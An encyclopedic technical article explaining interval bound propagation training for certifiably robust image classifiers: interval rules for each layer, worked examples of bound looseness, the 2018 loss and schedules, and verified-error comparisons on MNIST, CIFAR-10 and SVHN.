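# Interval Bound Propagation Training and Its Variants

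## Certified robustness and the idea of training on a bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training prepares neural networks so that a short computation can prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. It computes a range of possible values, instead of a single value, at every layer, and adjusts the weights until even the worst outcome in the final range is a good one. Researchers use it mostly on image classifiers, which take the pixel values of an image and return a score (a logit) for each class, then predict the class with the highest score. The method is part of certified robustness, a field that took shape in 2017 and 2018 in response to a weakness of ordinary classifiers.

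### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. If the input is an image, the altered version usually looks the same as the original to a person. Finding such a change takes little computation. Training computes how the loss, a number measuring how wrong the outputs are, depends on the weights. An attacker instead computes how the loss depends on the pixels and changes them to increase the loss.

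Most work on IBP measures the size of a perturbation by its largest change to any single input coordinate. For an image x and a perturbation radius ε, the allowed set S(x, ε) contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. This set is called an ℓ∞ ball, and it is shaped like a box. With pixel values between 0 and 1, common radii are 0.1 to 0.4 for MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The attacker may change all the pixels at once, raising some and lowering others. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its box has 2^784 corners, too many to check one by one.

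Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, measured how much adversarial attacks raise the error rate of a network with ordinary training. Their MNIST classifier misclassified 0.65% of unperturbed test images, but under attack it misclassified 27.72% at ε = 0.1 and 99.57% at ε = 0.2. On CIFAR-10 the error rate rose from 16.66% on unperturbed images to 87.24% under attack at ε = 2/255, which is two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

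### Why an attack cannot prove robustness

The natural remedy is to train on attacked images. Madry and colleagues (2018) wrote this down as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x,\varepsilon)} L(x', y; \theta) \Big]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, y the true class and L the loss. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst input in the box, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data. Madry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a point in the box, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats, often with several random restarts. Adversarial training uses the resulting images as training data, and it produces networks that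 resist strong attacks well.

The robustness of networks trained with PGD is not guaranteed, though. PGD returns one point in the box, and the loss at that point is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the maximum also falls, and that a failed attack does not show that no successful one exists.

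Gowal and colleagues give an example of PGD missing an adversarial image. They trained a medium-sized network for robustness at ε = 0.1 and attacked it on an MNIST test image of an "eight", using 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst image they found as an "eight". An exhaustive solver then found an image within the same radius that the network classifies as a "two". They plotted the loss around the original image and found two causes. The successful perturbation was in a corner of the allowed region, which PGD with a fixed step size tends to miss because it bounces between the edges. The gradient also pointed away from the true worst case over a large part of the region.

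One image doesn't show how often this happens, but the history of the field suggested that it was common. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, recall that new attacks kept defeating proposed defences, and that researchers broke many of the defences submitted to one leading conference before its review period ended.

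### Complete and incomplete verification

Verification proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction, rather than searching for one that does. It does this by showing that every margin, the score of the true class minus the score of another class, stays positive over the whole box of allowed inputs.

Given enough time, a complete verifier decides exactly whether an allowed perturbation can change the network's prediction. It encodes the network as a logic problem or a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) and branches over the neurons that the perturbation can switch on or off. The problem is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially in the worst case. Gowal and colleagues allowed their solver ten minutes per image, and on one small MNIST network it ran out of time on 3 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1 and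 on 58 at ε = 0.3. If a faster fallback method also failed, they counted the image as attackable.

An incomplete verifier computes a set, called a relaxation, that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can reach, and checks the margins on that set. If the margins are positive throughout the set, the input is certified as robust. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the point that violates the margin may be one that no real input produces. Incomplete methods may therefore fail to certify a robust input, but they never certify a vulnerable one. They are also fast enough to run inside a training loop.

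Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves the correct classification over the whole box, and verified error is 100% minus that share. A network's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Gowal and colleagues trained had 45.1% error under attack and 50.0% verified error at a perturbation radius of 2/255, so its true worst-case error at that radius is between those two figures.

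### What a certificate means

A certificate at radius ε guarantees that the network gives the same class to every input in S(x, ε), but not that the class is correct. A network that classified every image as a seven would be certified on every image. Certified accuracy therefore counts a certified prediction only if it is correct, which researchers can check on a test set because they know the labels.

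Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that in deployed systems, where nobody knows the true label, a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input of a different class, and that class may be the correct one. They also claim that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has already tampered with the input.

This last claim needs a qualification when the radius is fixed. Suppose an attacker changes the predicted class by turning x into x′, moving no coordinate by more than ε. Then x lies in the box of radius ε around x′ and has a different predicted class, so no sound verifier can certify x′ at radius ε. Wong and Kolter use this to detect attacks. They flag every input that lacks a certificate, which catches every successful attack within ε but also raises some false alarms. The warning from Cullen and colleagues applies when the attacker moves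 the pixels further than the certified radius, or when the network already misclassified the clean image. They acknowledge that the prediction stays constant if the attacker stays within the certified region.

Certificates have other limits that are harder to overcome. Each guarantee covers only one kind of change, up to a fixed size. A box of radius 0.1 does not contain an image in which a single pixel has changed by 0.5 nor, in general, one in which the digit has shifted or rotated slightly. The guarantee also does not protect against backdoors planted during training or theft of the model. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples.

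They conclude from this that current guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security". They answer the objection that partial protection is still protection by arguing that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent. They support this prediction largely by analogy with differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, rather than with cases of users who were misled. The warning seems fair for anyone selling a certified system, but it doesn't challenge the mathematics of the certificate.

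### From proving to training

An incomplete verifier can usually prove very little about a network after ordinary training. Certified training therefore puts the verifier's bound into the loss, so that training produces a network whose robustness the verifier can prove.

The argument is short. For the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the loss on an input depends only on the margins m_j between the true class y and each other class j:

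$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-m_j}\Big)$$

Raising any margin lowers the loss. Now let $\underline{m}_j$ be a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the box. At every point of the box each true margin is at least as large as its lower bound, so the loss there is at most the loss computed from the lower bounds. This holds at the worst point too:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x,\varepsilon)} L(x', y; \theta) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

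Zhang and colleagues credit this inequality to Wong and Kolter. A computer can evaluate and differentiate the right-hand side, so ordinary gradient training can minimise it. If this training loss falls below log 2, the sum of exponentials is below 1, so every lower bound is positive and the input is certified.

Minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss is safe in the sense that the true worst-case loss can never exceed the bound. Zhang and colleagues write that minimising the bound guarantees that the robust loss is minimised as well, which is a little too strong, because the weights that give the lowest bound may not give the lowest true worst-case loss.

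The upper bound on the worst-case loss can be too high for two reasons. The bounds on the individual margins may be loose, which is the problem most of the later research addresses. But even when every margin bound is exact, the inequality can be strict, because the perturbation that most favours one wrong class need not be the one that most favours another. Suppose a classifier has two wrong classes and its loss peaks at two points of the box, with margins of 1 and 5 at one point and 5 and 1 at the other. The true worst-case loss is log(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵), about 0.32. The bound combines the two worst margins as if they occurred together, which gives log(1 + 2e⁻¹), about 0.55. Both figures are below log 2, so the input is certified either way, but training on the bound penalises a combination of margins that no single input produces.

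A loose bound thus causes problems in training as well as in verification, because gradient descent uses some of the network's capacity to tighten the bound. When the first methods appeared, it was unclear how much this mattered.

### Boxes and polytopes

The oldest component of interval bound propagation training is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers so that the resulting range is certain to contain the true answer. Gowal and colleagues trace it to Teruo Sunaga's 1958 work on interval algebra in numerical analysis. Applied to a network, it gives a box around the values of each layer and takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes.

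Wong and Kolter began from a tighter shape. Their networks use the ReLU activation, which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the input ẑ to such a neuron can lie anywhere between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron behaves as a straight line and there is nothing to relax. If they lie on either side of zero, the neuron is unstable, and its output z follows a bent line. Wong and Kolter replace the bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it:

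$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l}$$

All the constraints are now linear, so the reachable outputs lie inside a convex polytope, and finding the smallest margin over that polytope is a linear program. Solving one for each image and each wrong class would take far too long. However, every linear program has a dual problem, and any feasible solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that this dual has the form of a network almost identical to the one that training uses to compute gradients, so a single backward pass gives a usable bound on the margin.

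The method is slow because the triangle needs l and u for every neuron, and computing them means running the same procedure layer after layer. Gowal and colleagues timed a later, faster version at two minutes per pass through the MNIST training data on a small network, where ordinary training took 1.5 seconds. With the original method, Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST classifier with a verified error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1. A concurrent method by Raghunathan and colleagues, which applied only to two-layer networks, had reached 35%.

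Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) brought the box into training from program analysis. Their paper, *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced a method known as DiffAI. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique for proving facts about every run of a program by executing it on descriptions of sets of values. They offered several kinds of description that trade precision for speed, including the box and the zonotope, a symmetric polytope that tracks some of the dependence between neurons. Because the whole computation is differentiable, they could train on its result, and the method scaled to much larger networks than that of Raghunathan and colleagues.

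The box was the crudest of these shapes, and in 2018 there was little reason to expect it to work well. Wong and Kolter had found that bounds computed from how far each layer can stretch a perturbation, which are closely related to the interval bound, were worse than their polytope bounds by many orders of magnitude. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues trained networks using the box and reported lower verified error than methods with tighter bounds at most of the perturbation radii they tried.

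## How interval bounds pass through a network

A feed-forward network alternates between affine layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix and add a constant vector, and activation functions such as the ReLU, which change each number in the result separately. Interval bound propagation needs one rule for affine layers and one for activation functions. It starts from the box of allowed inputs and applies the rules layer by layer until it has a range for every margin.

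### Affine layers

Suppose an affine layer computes h = Wz + b, and each input coordinate z_j can lie anywhere between a lower bound l_j and an upper bound u_j. It is convenient to describe these intervals by their centres and radii:

$$\mu = \frac{u + l}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{u - l}{2}$$

Every allowed input then has the form μ + δ, where no δ_j is larger than r_j in absolute value. The i-th output is

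$$h_i = (W\mu + b)_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The first term is fixed. The sum is largest if δ_j equals r_j wherever the weight W_ij is positive and −r_j wherever it is negative, because each term then contributes |W_ij| r_j. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value. The new centre and radius are therefore

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is the matrix of the absolute values of the weights. The constant b moves the centre and leaves the radius alone. Take a neuron that computes 3z₁ − 2z₂ + 1, with z₁ in [0, 2] and z₂ in [1, 2]. The centres are 1 and 1.5 and the radii 1 and 0.5, so the output has centre 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 and radius 3 + 1 = 4, and its interval is [−3, 5].

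After one affine layer, the interval for any single neuron is exact, because the neuron reaches its lower and upper bounds at two opposite corners of the input box. IBP becomes loose only when a later layer combines several neurons.

The rule takes a box as input, but the perturbation set can have another shape. If the attacker may instead move the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the largest change in h_i is ε times the Euclidean length of the i-th row of W. This gives an interval for every neuron in the first layer, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, the rules for later layers stay the same.

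### Activations, convolutions and normalisation

The ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are all increasing functions, so on an interval [l, u] each is smallest at l and largest at u. IBP therefore passes the interval through such a function σ by computing [σ(l), σ(u)]. For the ReLU this is [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It is an affine layer whose matrix is mostly zeros and repeats the same few weights. An implementation can compute the interval bounds without writing out that matrix, by running the ordinary convolution on the centres of the input intervals and a second convolution on their radii, using the absolute values of the kernel and no constant term. For example, the kernel (1, −2, 1) detects lines in a row of pixels. On a uniform grey row it outputs 0, and if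 every pixel can vary by up to ε, the output interval is [−4ε, 4ε]. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, count k² inputs per channel for a kernel of width k, so each output of a 3 × 3 convolution over 64 channels depends on 576 numbers.

Pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values, are also easy to bound. Raising a value in a group never lowers the group's maximum or average, so IBP pools the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. *SHIELD* (2025), a paper on networks that learn a series of tasks, recommends average pooling because it often gives tighter and more stable bounds. It also has its own rule for batch normalisation, which takes more care.

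Batch normalisation subtracts from each neuron its mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation s, then multiplies by a learned scale a and adds a learned shift. After training, the mean and standard deviation are constants, so the layer is affine, acts on each neuron separately and multiplies its radius by |a|/s. During training, both statistics depend on the batch and can be computed from different values. Shi and colleagues follow earlier work and compute them from the unperturbed images, then use the same statistics for the lower and upper bounds. *SHIELD* computes them over the lower and upper bounds of the batch pooled together. If a is negative, the two bounds change places, and the implementation must swap them back. The centre-and-radius form does this automatically because it uses |a|.

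Normalisation does not by itself make intervals tighter. Shi and colleagues note that dividing by a standard deviation below 1 widens the interval.

Some networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. IBP adds the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds, so the widths add too, and the resulting interval can be much wider than the true range. If x lies in [−1, 1] and the layer computes −x/2, the sum is x/2 and lies in [−0.5, 0.5], but IBP gives [−1.5, 1.5].

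### What the bounds cost

The affine rule has an equivalent form that works on the bounds directly. Let W₊ contain the positive weights and W₋ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\underline{h} = W_+\,l + W_-\,u + b, \qquad \overline{h} = W_+\,u + W_-\,l + b$$

Passing lower and upper bounds through an affine layer takes four matrix multiplications, whereas the centre-and-radius form takes two. Gowal and colleagues therefore use centres and radii in the affine layers and switch to lower and upper bounds for the activations. Switching takes a little time, but most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, so the total is about two forward passes. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives a figure of four network evaluations because it counts the lower-and-upper-bound form.

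The centre of the interval cannot be used as the ordinary prediction, because a ReLU can shift it away from the clean value. Suppose a ReLU's input has the interval [−1, 3] and the clean image gives the centre value, 1. The ReLU outputs 1 for the clean image, but its output interval is [0, 3], whose centre is 1.5. A training loss that also includes the clean prediction therefore needs a separate pass for it, so Gowal and colleagues describe IBP as two additional passes. On their small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP training, a little over twice as long as ordinary training, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps.

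IBP needs this little computation because each layer's bounds depend only on those of the layer before. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (2019) reports that the number of matrix-vector products is proportional to the number of layers. Methods that bound each neuron by linear functions of the input need far more if they compute all the intermediate bounds the same way. According to *IBP Regularization*, the amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them.

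### A network with two hidden neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows both how the rules work and how they fail. It has two inputs, and the clean input is (1, 0). With ε = 0.4, x₁ lies in [0.6, 1.4] and x₂ in [−0.4, 0.4]. The hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

and applies a ReLU to each, giving z₁ and z₂. The margin of the true class over the only other class is z₁ − z₂ + 1.

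Both hidden neurons have centre 1 and radius 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so both intervals are [0.2, 1.8]. The ReLU leaves them unchanged because they are entirely positive. For the margin, IBP combines the lowest z₁ with the highest z₂ and gets a lower bound of 0.2 − 1.8 + 1 = −0.6. The bound is negative, so IBP does not certify the input.

Yet the input is robust. Since both neurons are always positive, the ReLUs do nothing here, and the margin is

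$$(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) + 1 = 2x_2 + 1$$

This is smallest at x₂ = −0.4, where it is 0.2. The network classifies every input in the box correctly.

For any radius ε below 0.5, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 1 − 4ε and the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify this input for radii below 0.25, half the range over which the network is robust.

### Why the box is too large

The margin was loose even though the intervals for h₁ and h₂ were exact, because a box stores one range per neuron and nothing about which values occur together. The pairs (h₁, h₂) that the network can produce form a tilted square with corners at (0.2, 1), (1, 0.2), (1.8, 1) and (1, 1.8). The box around it has twice the area. IBP's worst margin is at the box corner (0.2, 1.8), which would require x₂ = −0.8, twice as far from the clean input as the attacker can go.

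The extra width comes from the input x₁, which reaches the margin along two paths, one through each hidden neuron. The first path adds x₁ and the second subtracts it, so it cancels out. IBP takes the absolute values of the weights at every layer, which removes the signs before the two contributions can cancel. It adds 0.4 for each path, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.8 between −0.6 and 0.2.

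In a network with only affine layers, the exact output radius for two layers is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. The centres agree. The radii are equal if, for every input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. The ratio of the exact width to the IBP width is called the propagation tightness, and it is 0.5 in the example. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) uses this ratio to analyse training.

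A second network differs only in its weights, with h₁ = x₁ + 1, h₂ = x₂ + 1 and margin z₁ − z₂. The clean input is again (1, 0) and ε is again 0.4, so h₁ lies in [1.6, 2.4] and h₂ in [0.6, 1.4]. IBP's lower bound on the margin is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. This is the true minimum, because the two neurons depend on different inputs and the attacker can choose their values independently. Both networks have a margin of 1 at the clean input and a worst margin of 0.2, but IBP certifies only the second. The tightness of the interval bound therefore depends on the weights, which training can change.

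Depth makes the problem worse, since every layer starts from a box that is already too large. In a network without activations where each layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, each output is a sum of two inputs with weights of size 1/√2, so IBP multiplies the radius by √2 at every layer. Eight layers return every point to where it started, but IBP's box is then 16 times too wide. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect, because each step wraps the set in a new box. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) prove that under random rotations in many dimensions, the box also grows exponentially with the number of layers, and grows faster when the layers are wider. Their theorem covers only untrained linear networks, so it gives little information about how loose the bound will be on a network trained with IBP.

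The standard remedy is to track the dependencies. Krukowski and colleagues adapt affine arithmetic, which writes every neuron as a linear expression in the input perturbations and computes an interval only at the end. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes to the two inputs, the neurons in the first example are z₁ = 1 + d₁ + d₂ and z₂ = 1 + d₁ − d₂. Subtracting them cancels d₁, so the margin is 1 + 2d₂, with the correct range [0.2, 1.8]. However, the running time is no longer fixed, because the expressions can grow longer from layer to layer.

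Other remedies involve solving optimisation problems. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes optimisation-based bound tightening, which minimises and maximises each neuron's input separately and can take the dependencies into account. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the boxes in the hidden layers with polytopes, and each extra face direction requires solving another semidefinite program, a computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation problem. These methods are better suited to analysing a trained network than to training one, because training would repeat the calculation for every image at every step.

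### Merging the last layer with the margin

One part of the looseness takes almost no extra computation to remove. The last affine layer computes the scores, and the margin is the difference between two of them. The obvious way to get a lower bound on the margin is to compute an interval for every score, then subtract the upper bound of the other class from the lower bound of the true class. The scores at these ends of their intervals are called the worst-case logits. They often cannot occur together, because both scores depend on the same hidden neurons.

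Gowal and colleagues avoid this by treating the subtraction as part of the last layer, a step they call elision. Let w_y and w_j be the rows of weights for the true class y and another class j. Their margin is itself an affine function of the last hidden layer:

$$m_j = (w_y - w_j)\cdot z + b_y - b_j$$

The affine rule then gives its lower bound directly:

$$\underline{m}_j = (w_y - w_j)\cdot \mu + b_y - b_j - |w_y - w_j|\cdot r$$

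Subtracting the score intervals instead would replace |w_y − w_j| with |w_y| + |w_j|, which is never smaller, so merging never makes the bound worse.

Let z₁ and z₂ both lie in [0.2, 1.8], and let the true class have the score z₁ + z₂ and the other class the score z₁. Bounded separately, the first score is at least 0.4 and the second at most 1.8, which gives a lower bound of −1.4 on the margin. The merged rule gives the correct lower bound of 0.2, because z₁ appears in both scores and cancels, leaving a margin of z₂. In general, each hidden neuron to which the two classes give weights of the same sign improves the bound by twice the smaller weight, in absolute value, times the neuron's radius. If the weights have opposite signs or one is zero, that neuron brings no improvement. This is why merging does not help in the first example, where IBP had already lost the information about x₁ before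 the last layer.

Zhang and colleagues write the margins as Cf(x), where each row of the matrix C has a 1 for the true class and a −1 for one of the others. Merging then means multiplying C by the last weight matrix, which gives a single affine layer that outputs the margins. C depends on the true class, so a ten-class problem needs ten versions. Gowal and colleagues found that merging reduced the verified error of their networks by a small but consistent amount.

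### Stable and unstable neurons

The same trick would work through the whole network if there were no activations between the layers, because the composition of several affine layers is another affine layer. A ReLU prevents this only if its neuron is unstable. A neuron is stable if the lower bound l of its input is at least 0, which makes it always active, or if the upper bound u is at most 0, which makes it always inactive.

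IBP is exact for an inactive neuron, since the output interval is [0, 0] and adds nothing to the radius of any later neuron. An active neuron is linear over its input interval, and IBP loses only the dependence of its output on its input. Both neurons in the first example were active, so a method that tracked linear dependencies could recover the exact answer. Such a method generally cannot do this for an unstable neuron, because it has to replace the bent graph of the ReLU with a larger region that contains it.

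For an input in [−1, 3], the box contains every pair of an input in that range and an output between 0 and 3. It includes an input of −1 with an output of 3, where the true output is 0. The box has an area of 12, while Wong and Kolter's triangle has an area of 1.5. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares the same two shapes and still uses the interval rules of 2018 unchanged.

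Two unstable neurons are enough to show the effect on a later layer. Let t lie in [−1, 1], and let one neuron compute ReLU(t) and another ReLU(−t). Each output lies in [0, 1]. Their sum is |t|, which never exceeds 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2 because it ignores the fact that one neuron is off whenever the other is on. The triangle relaxation keeps enough of this relation to give the exact bound of 1, since it limits the first output to at most (1 + t)/2 and the second to at most (1 − t)/2, and these limits add up to 1.

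Unstable neurons also narrow intervals. The ReLU cuts off the negative part, so an input range of [−1, 3], with width 4, becomes an output range of [0, 3], with width 3. The neuron's outputs all lie in this smaller range.

Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose the margin in the first example were the input to another ReLU. Its true range is [0.2, 1.8], so the neuron is always active, but IBP computes [−0.6, 2.6] and classifies it as unstable. A tighter method that takes its intermediate bounds from IBP would then use a triangle relaxation, even though the ReLU is linear over the true range. A complete verifier using the same bounds might branch on the neuron unnecessarily.

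## The 2018 training recipe and its results

Mirman and colleagues had shown that a network can be trained on box bounds. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind kept the same bound but changed the training. They merged the last layer with the margin calculation, used a different loss, and increased the perturbation size slowly from zero. In their ablation experiment, none of the networks learned anything without that slow increase.

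### The loss

The loss has two terms, the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image and the cross-entropy on the worst-case logits. In the worst-case logits, the logit of the true class y is at its lower bound and every other logit is at its upper bound.

Suppose a network with three classes gives a clean image the logits 3.5, 0 and 1.5, where the first class is the true one. The clean loss is log(1 + e^(−3.5) + e^(−2)), about 0.15. Suppose also that IBP bounds the three logits by the intervals [2, 5], [−1, 1] and [0, 3]. The worst-case logits are then 2, 1 and 3, which give a loss of log(1 + e^(−1) + e), about 1.41. The clean prediction is right, but the worst-case loss is large because the bounds do not rule out that the third class overtakes the first.

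With a merged last layer, the worst-case logit is 0 for the true class. For each other class, it is the negative of the lower bound on the true class's margin over that class. The second term of the training loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

A weight κ between 0 and 1 mixes the two terms:

$$L = \kappa \, \ell(z, y) + (1 - \kappa)\, \ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y)$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, z the clean logits and ẑ(ε) the worst-case logits. Setting κ = 1 gives ordinary training, and κ = 0 trains the network on the bound alone. With κ = 1/2, the loss in the example is about 0.78.

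The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the clean term is never larger than the other term. It can still be used to test for certification, but with a stricter threshold. Since the clean term cannot be negative, IBP certifies any image whose total loss is below (1 − κ) log 2, or about 0.35 for κ = 1/2.

The clean term helps clean accuracy by rewarding the network for classifying an unperturbed image correctly even when IBP cannot certify it. Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off when they re-ran IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When κ fell from 1 to 1/2 during training, the network had 49.01% clean error and 72.68% verified error. When κ fell from 1 to 0, it had 58.43% clean error and 70.81% verified error. Keeping the clean term through the end of training therefore lowered clean error by more than nine percentage points and raised verified error by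 less than two. The researchers also found that the starting value of κ mattered much less than the final one.

Gowal and colleagues write that a final κ of 1/2 works well on all their datasets. According to their list of training parameters, they tried both 0 and 1/2 and kept whichever gave the better result.

### The schedules for ε and κ

Training starts with a warm-up on the clean loss alone. During the ramp-up that follows, ε rises linearly from 0 to its target while κ falls linearly from 1 to its final value. Both then stay fixed. The change is gradual because at ε = 0 the worst-case logits equal the clean ones, so the two terms of the loss are the same.

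On CIFAR-10 the whole run takes 100,000 steps. For a test radius of 8/255 and a final κ of 1/2, the schedule is:

| Steps | ε | κ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5,000 (warm-up) | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 to 55,000 (ramp-up) | rises from 0 to 8.8/255 | falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 55,000 to 60,000 | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 60,000 to 90,000 | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 90,000 to 100,000 | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

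At step 30,000, halfway through the ramp-up, ε is 4.4/255 and κ is 0.75. The first drop in the learning rate comes 5,000 steps after ε reaches its target.

Each CIFAR-10 training step uses 1,600 images, so the 100,000 steps amount to 3,200 epochs, or passes through the 50,000-image training set. Half of the steps are ramp-up. Gowal and colleagues ran this on 32 tensor processing units, Google's chips for machine learning. Their MNIST schedule is far lighter, with 60,000 steps of 100 images on a single graphics card. It has 2,000 steps of warm-up and 10,000 of ramp-up. Later researchers shortened the CIFAR-10 schedule considerably.

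The training radius in the table is 10% larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues found that training with some excess makes a network's robustness carry over better to images outside the training set. They always used 10% on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. On MNIST the best excess was usually much larger. A network trained at 0.2 had the lowest verified error at a test radius of 0.1, and a network trained at 0.4 had the lowest at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

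### One training step

A single step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows.

1. Read the current ε and κ off the schedule.
2. Take 1,600 training images with their labels, and shift and flip the images at random.
3. Run the images through the network and compute the clean loss.
4. Put a box of radius ε around each image. The radius refers to pixel values between 0 and 1. The network normalises each colour channel first, so divide the radius by that channel's standard deviation.
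5. Carry the box through the network with the interval rules, as far as the last hidden layer.
6. For each wrong class, compute the lower bound on the margin with the merged last layer, and build the worst-case logits from these bounds.
7. Compute the cross-entropy on the worst-case logits, mix it with the clean loss using κ, and average over the batch.
8. Compute the gradient of this average and update the weights with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent.

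The gradient in step 8 goes through both the clean prediction and the interval arithmetic, so training can lower the loss by improving the scores or by narrowing the intervals.

### Exact verification with a mixed-integer solver

Training on one verifier's bound tends to produce networks that only that verifier can certify. If each method were evaluated with its own bound, the results would depend on both the robustness of the network and the quality of the bound, so Gowal and colleagues checked the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks with a complete verifier.

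For each test image the verifier solves a mixed-integer program that looks for the smallest margin in the box. The affine layers are linear constraints already. An unstable ReLU with input ẑ between l and u needs an extra variable a that may only be 0 or 1. Its output z must then satisfy

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad z \le \hat z - l\,(1 - a)$$

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force z to be 0, and the second then allows only inputs that are zero or negative. With a = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal ẑ, and the first then allows only inputs that are zero or positive. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Gowal and colleagues took this formulation from earlier work by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake and solved the programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver. A network with k unstable neurons has up to 2^k combinations of values for the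 a variables, but the solver can usually rule out most of them without trying each one.

If a can take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe the triangle of Wong and Kolter, and the problem becomes a linear program. Gowal and colleagues used a linear relaxation of this kind when the exact solver ran out of time on an image. They counted images that neither method settled as errors, so the reported verified errors may be too high but not too low. The effect is small, at most 0.58 percentage points at ε = 0.3 for a small MNIST network trained with a competing method.

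On networks trained with IBP, the interval bound alone came close to the exact answer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it gave a verified error of 68.44%, compared with 67.96% from the solver.

### Verified error against earlier methods

In the 2019 conference version of the paper, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues compare IBP with three earlier methods. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues sped up Wong and Kolter's polytope method by estimating its bounds with random projections. Xiao and colleagues penalised unstable neurons during training so that an exact solver would have fewer cases to branch on. Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network to supply the dual solutions that give the bound.

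The comparison uses published figures as well as networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with the method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues. Every column of the table except the last gives verified error.

| Test set and radius | Best earlier published result | Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, retrained | IBP | Clean error of the IBP network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues) | 3.01% | 2.23% | 1.06% |
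| MNIST, 0.2 | 10.21% (Xiao and colleagues) | 7.27% | 4.48% | 1.66% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% (Xiao and colleagues) | 26.92% | 8.05% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues) | 49.96% | 49.98% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues) | 79.21% | 67.96% | 50.51% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 37.56% (Dvijotham and colleagues) | 37.96% | 37.60% | 14.82% |

The gain is largest at the larger radii. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP more than halved the best earlier verified error. The retrained polytope network at that radius also misclassified 13.52% of clean images, compared with 1.66% for IBP.

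At a radius of 0.1 the gain is smaller, and it is smaller still when measured against the retrained network. The retrained column is the fairer comparison because most of the published figures come from inexact verifiers and may overstate the true error.

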